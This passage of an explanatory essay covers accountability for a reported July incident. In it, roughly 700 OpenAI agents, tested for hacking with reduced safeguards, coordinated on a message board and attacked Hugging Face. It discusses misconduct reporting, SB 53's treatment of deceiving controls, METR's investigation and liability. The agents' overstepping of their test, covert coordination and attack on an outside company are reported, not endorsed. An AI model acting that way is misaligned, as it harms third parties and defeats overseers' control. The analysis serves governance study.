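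The human team could soon have too many reports to read. Suppose a company runs a million agents a day and ten of them witness serious misconduct. If nine of the ten report it, and one in a thousand of the others raises a false alarm, the team receives about 1,009 reports, of which nine are real. American officials had a similar problem after 2001, when they forwarded almost every reported threat. The company could use an AI system to sort the reports, but if that system ran on the same model as the agents, it might overlook the same problems they do. Reports also need to go outside the group, unlike the warnings that some July agents posted on the message board.

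The public, in turn, needs a way to learn about incidents from the companies. *How to Count AIs* discusses SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law counts a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring as a "critical safety incident" if it materially increases catastrophic risk, with an exception for evaluations. The July agents were taking an evaluation, but it tested hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue about whether the exception applies. The law also doesn't explain how to attribute an escape from human control to a model when many instances take part.

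With OpenAI's permission, METR investigated the July attack on the company's premises. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, for example to find out how often similar incidents happened during training. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticises OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. It calls for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after a plane crash, and for legislation to compel that access after serious incidents if companies don't agree to it.

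A company that expects to be sued has a reason to say as little as possible. In the United States, people who sue for damages after a crash can't use the NTSB's conclusions about its cause as evidence, so they have to prove their case in other ways. A similar rule for AI incidents could make companies more willing to help investigators, while still leaving them open to lawsuits.

### Who answers for the agents

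On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI had reduced some safeguards for the test, and in late May its staff had seen an agent using a message board. But the company intended the agents to work alone, and few people would have predicted that 700 of them would attack another company together. In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. By that standard California's argument is plausible, because a break-in at another company is an obvious danger of testing agents' hacking skills with reduced safeguards.

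All the agents in the July attack belonged to OpenAI, so nobody has to work out which of the 700 did what before holding the company responsible. Assigning responsibility would be harder if the agents had many owners. For such cases, *The Digital Gorilla* mentions no-fault compensation, an idea scholars have discussed for accidents involving self-driving cars. Victims would receive money without having to prove that anyone was careless. But companies would have little reason to take more care unless those with worse records paid more.

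Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that holding developers and owners liable won't be enough. They say that if a Walmart employee goes on a killing spree, it would be perverse to hold only Walmart responsible, because it can't watch every employee all the time. The comparison is less convincing for developers, who can train their agents from the start, record their reasoning and decide how many copies of them to make. Walmart has no such control over its employees, so the law can reasonably hold developers to a higher standard than ordinary employers.

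Grinbaum warns that calling the July agents a "rogue AI collective" invites people to blame the collective, which may reduce scrutiny of the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents. *The Digital Gorilla* runs the same risk by treating AI as a separate centre of power, and it accepts that doing so doesn't settle who is accountable for harm. A government that breaks the law can pay compensation, and voters can remove its leaders, but the agents' collective had no money, no leaders to vote out and no procedure for answering complaints.

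Grinbaum accepts that the agents may have acted together in ways no designer intended, but argues that their makers are still responsible for their own choices. He adds that anyone who proposes another experiment with AI agents should explain to the people it could affect why it would now be justified. That would apply to Rao's proposal to recreate the July conditions with better security.
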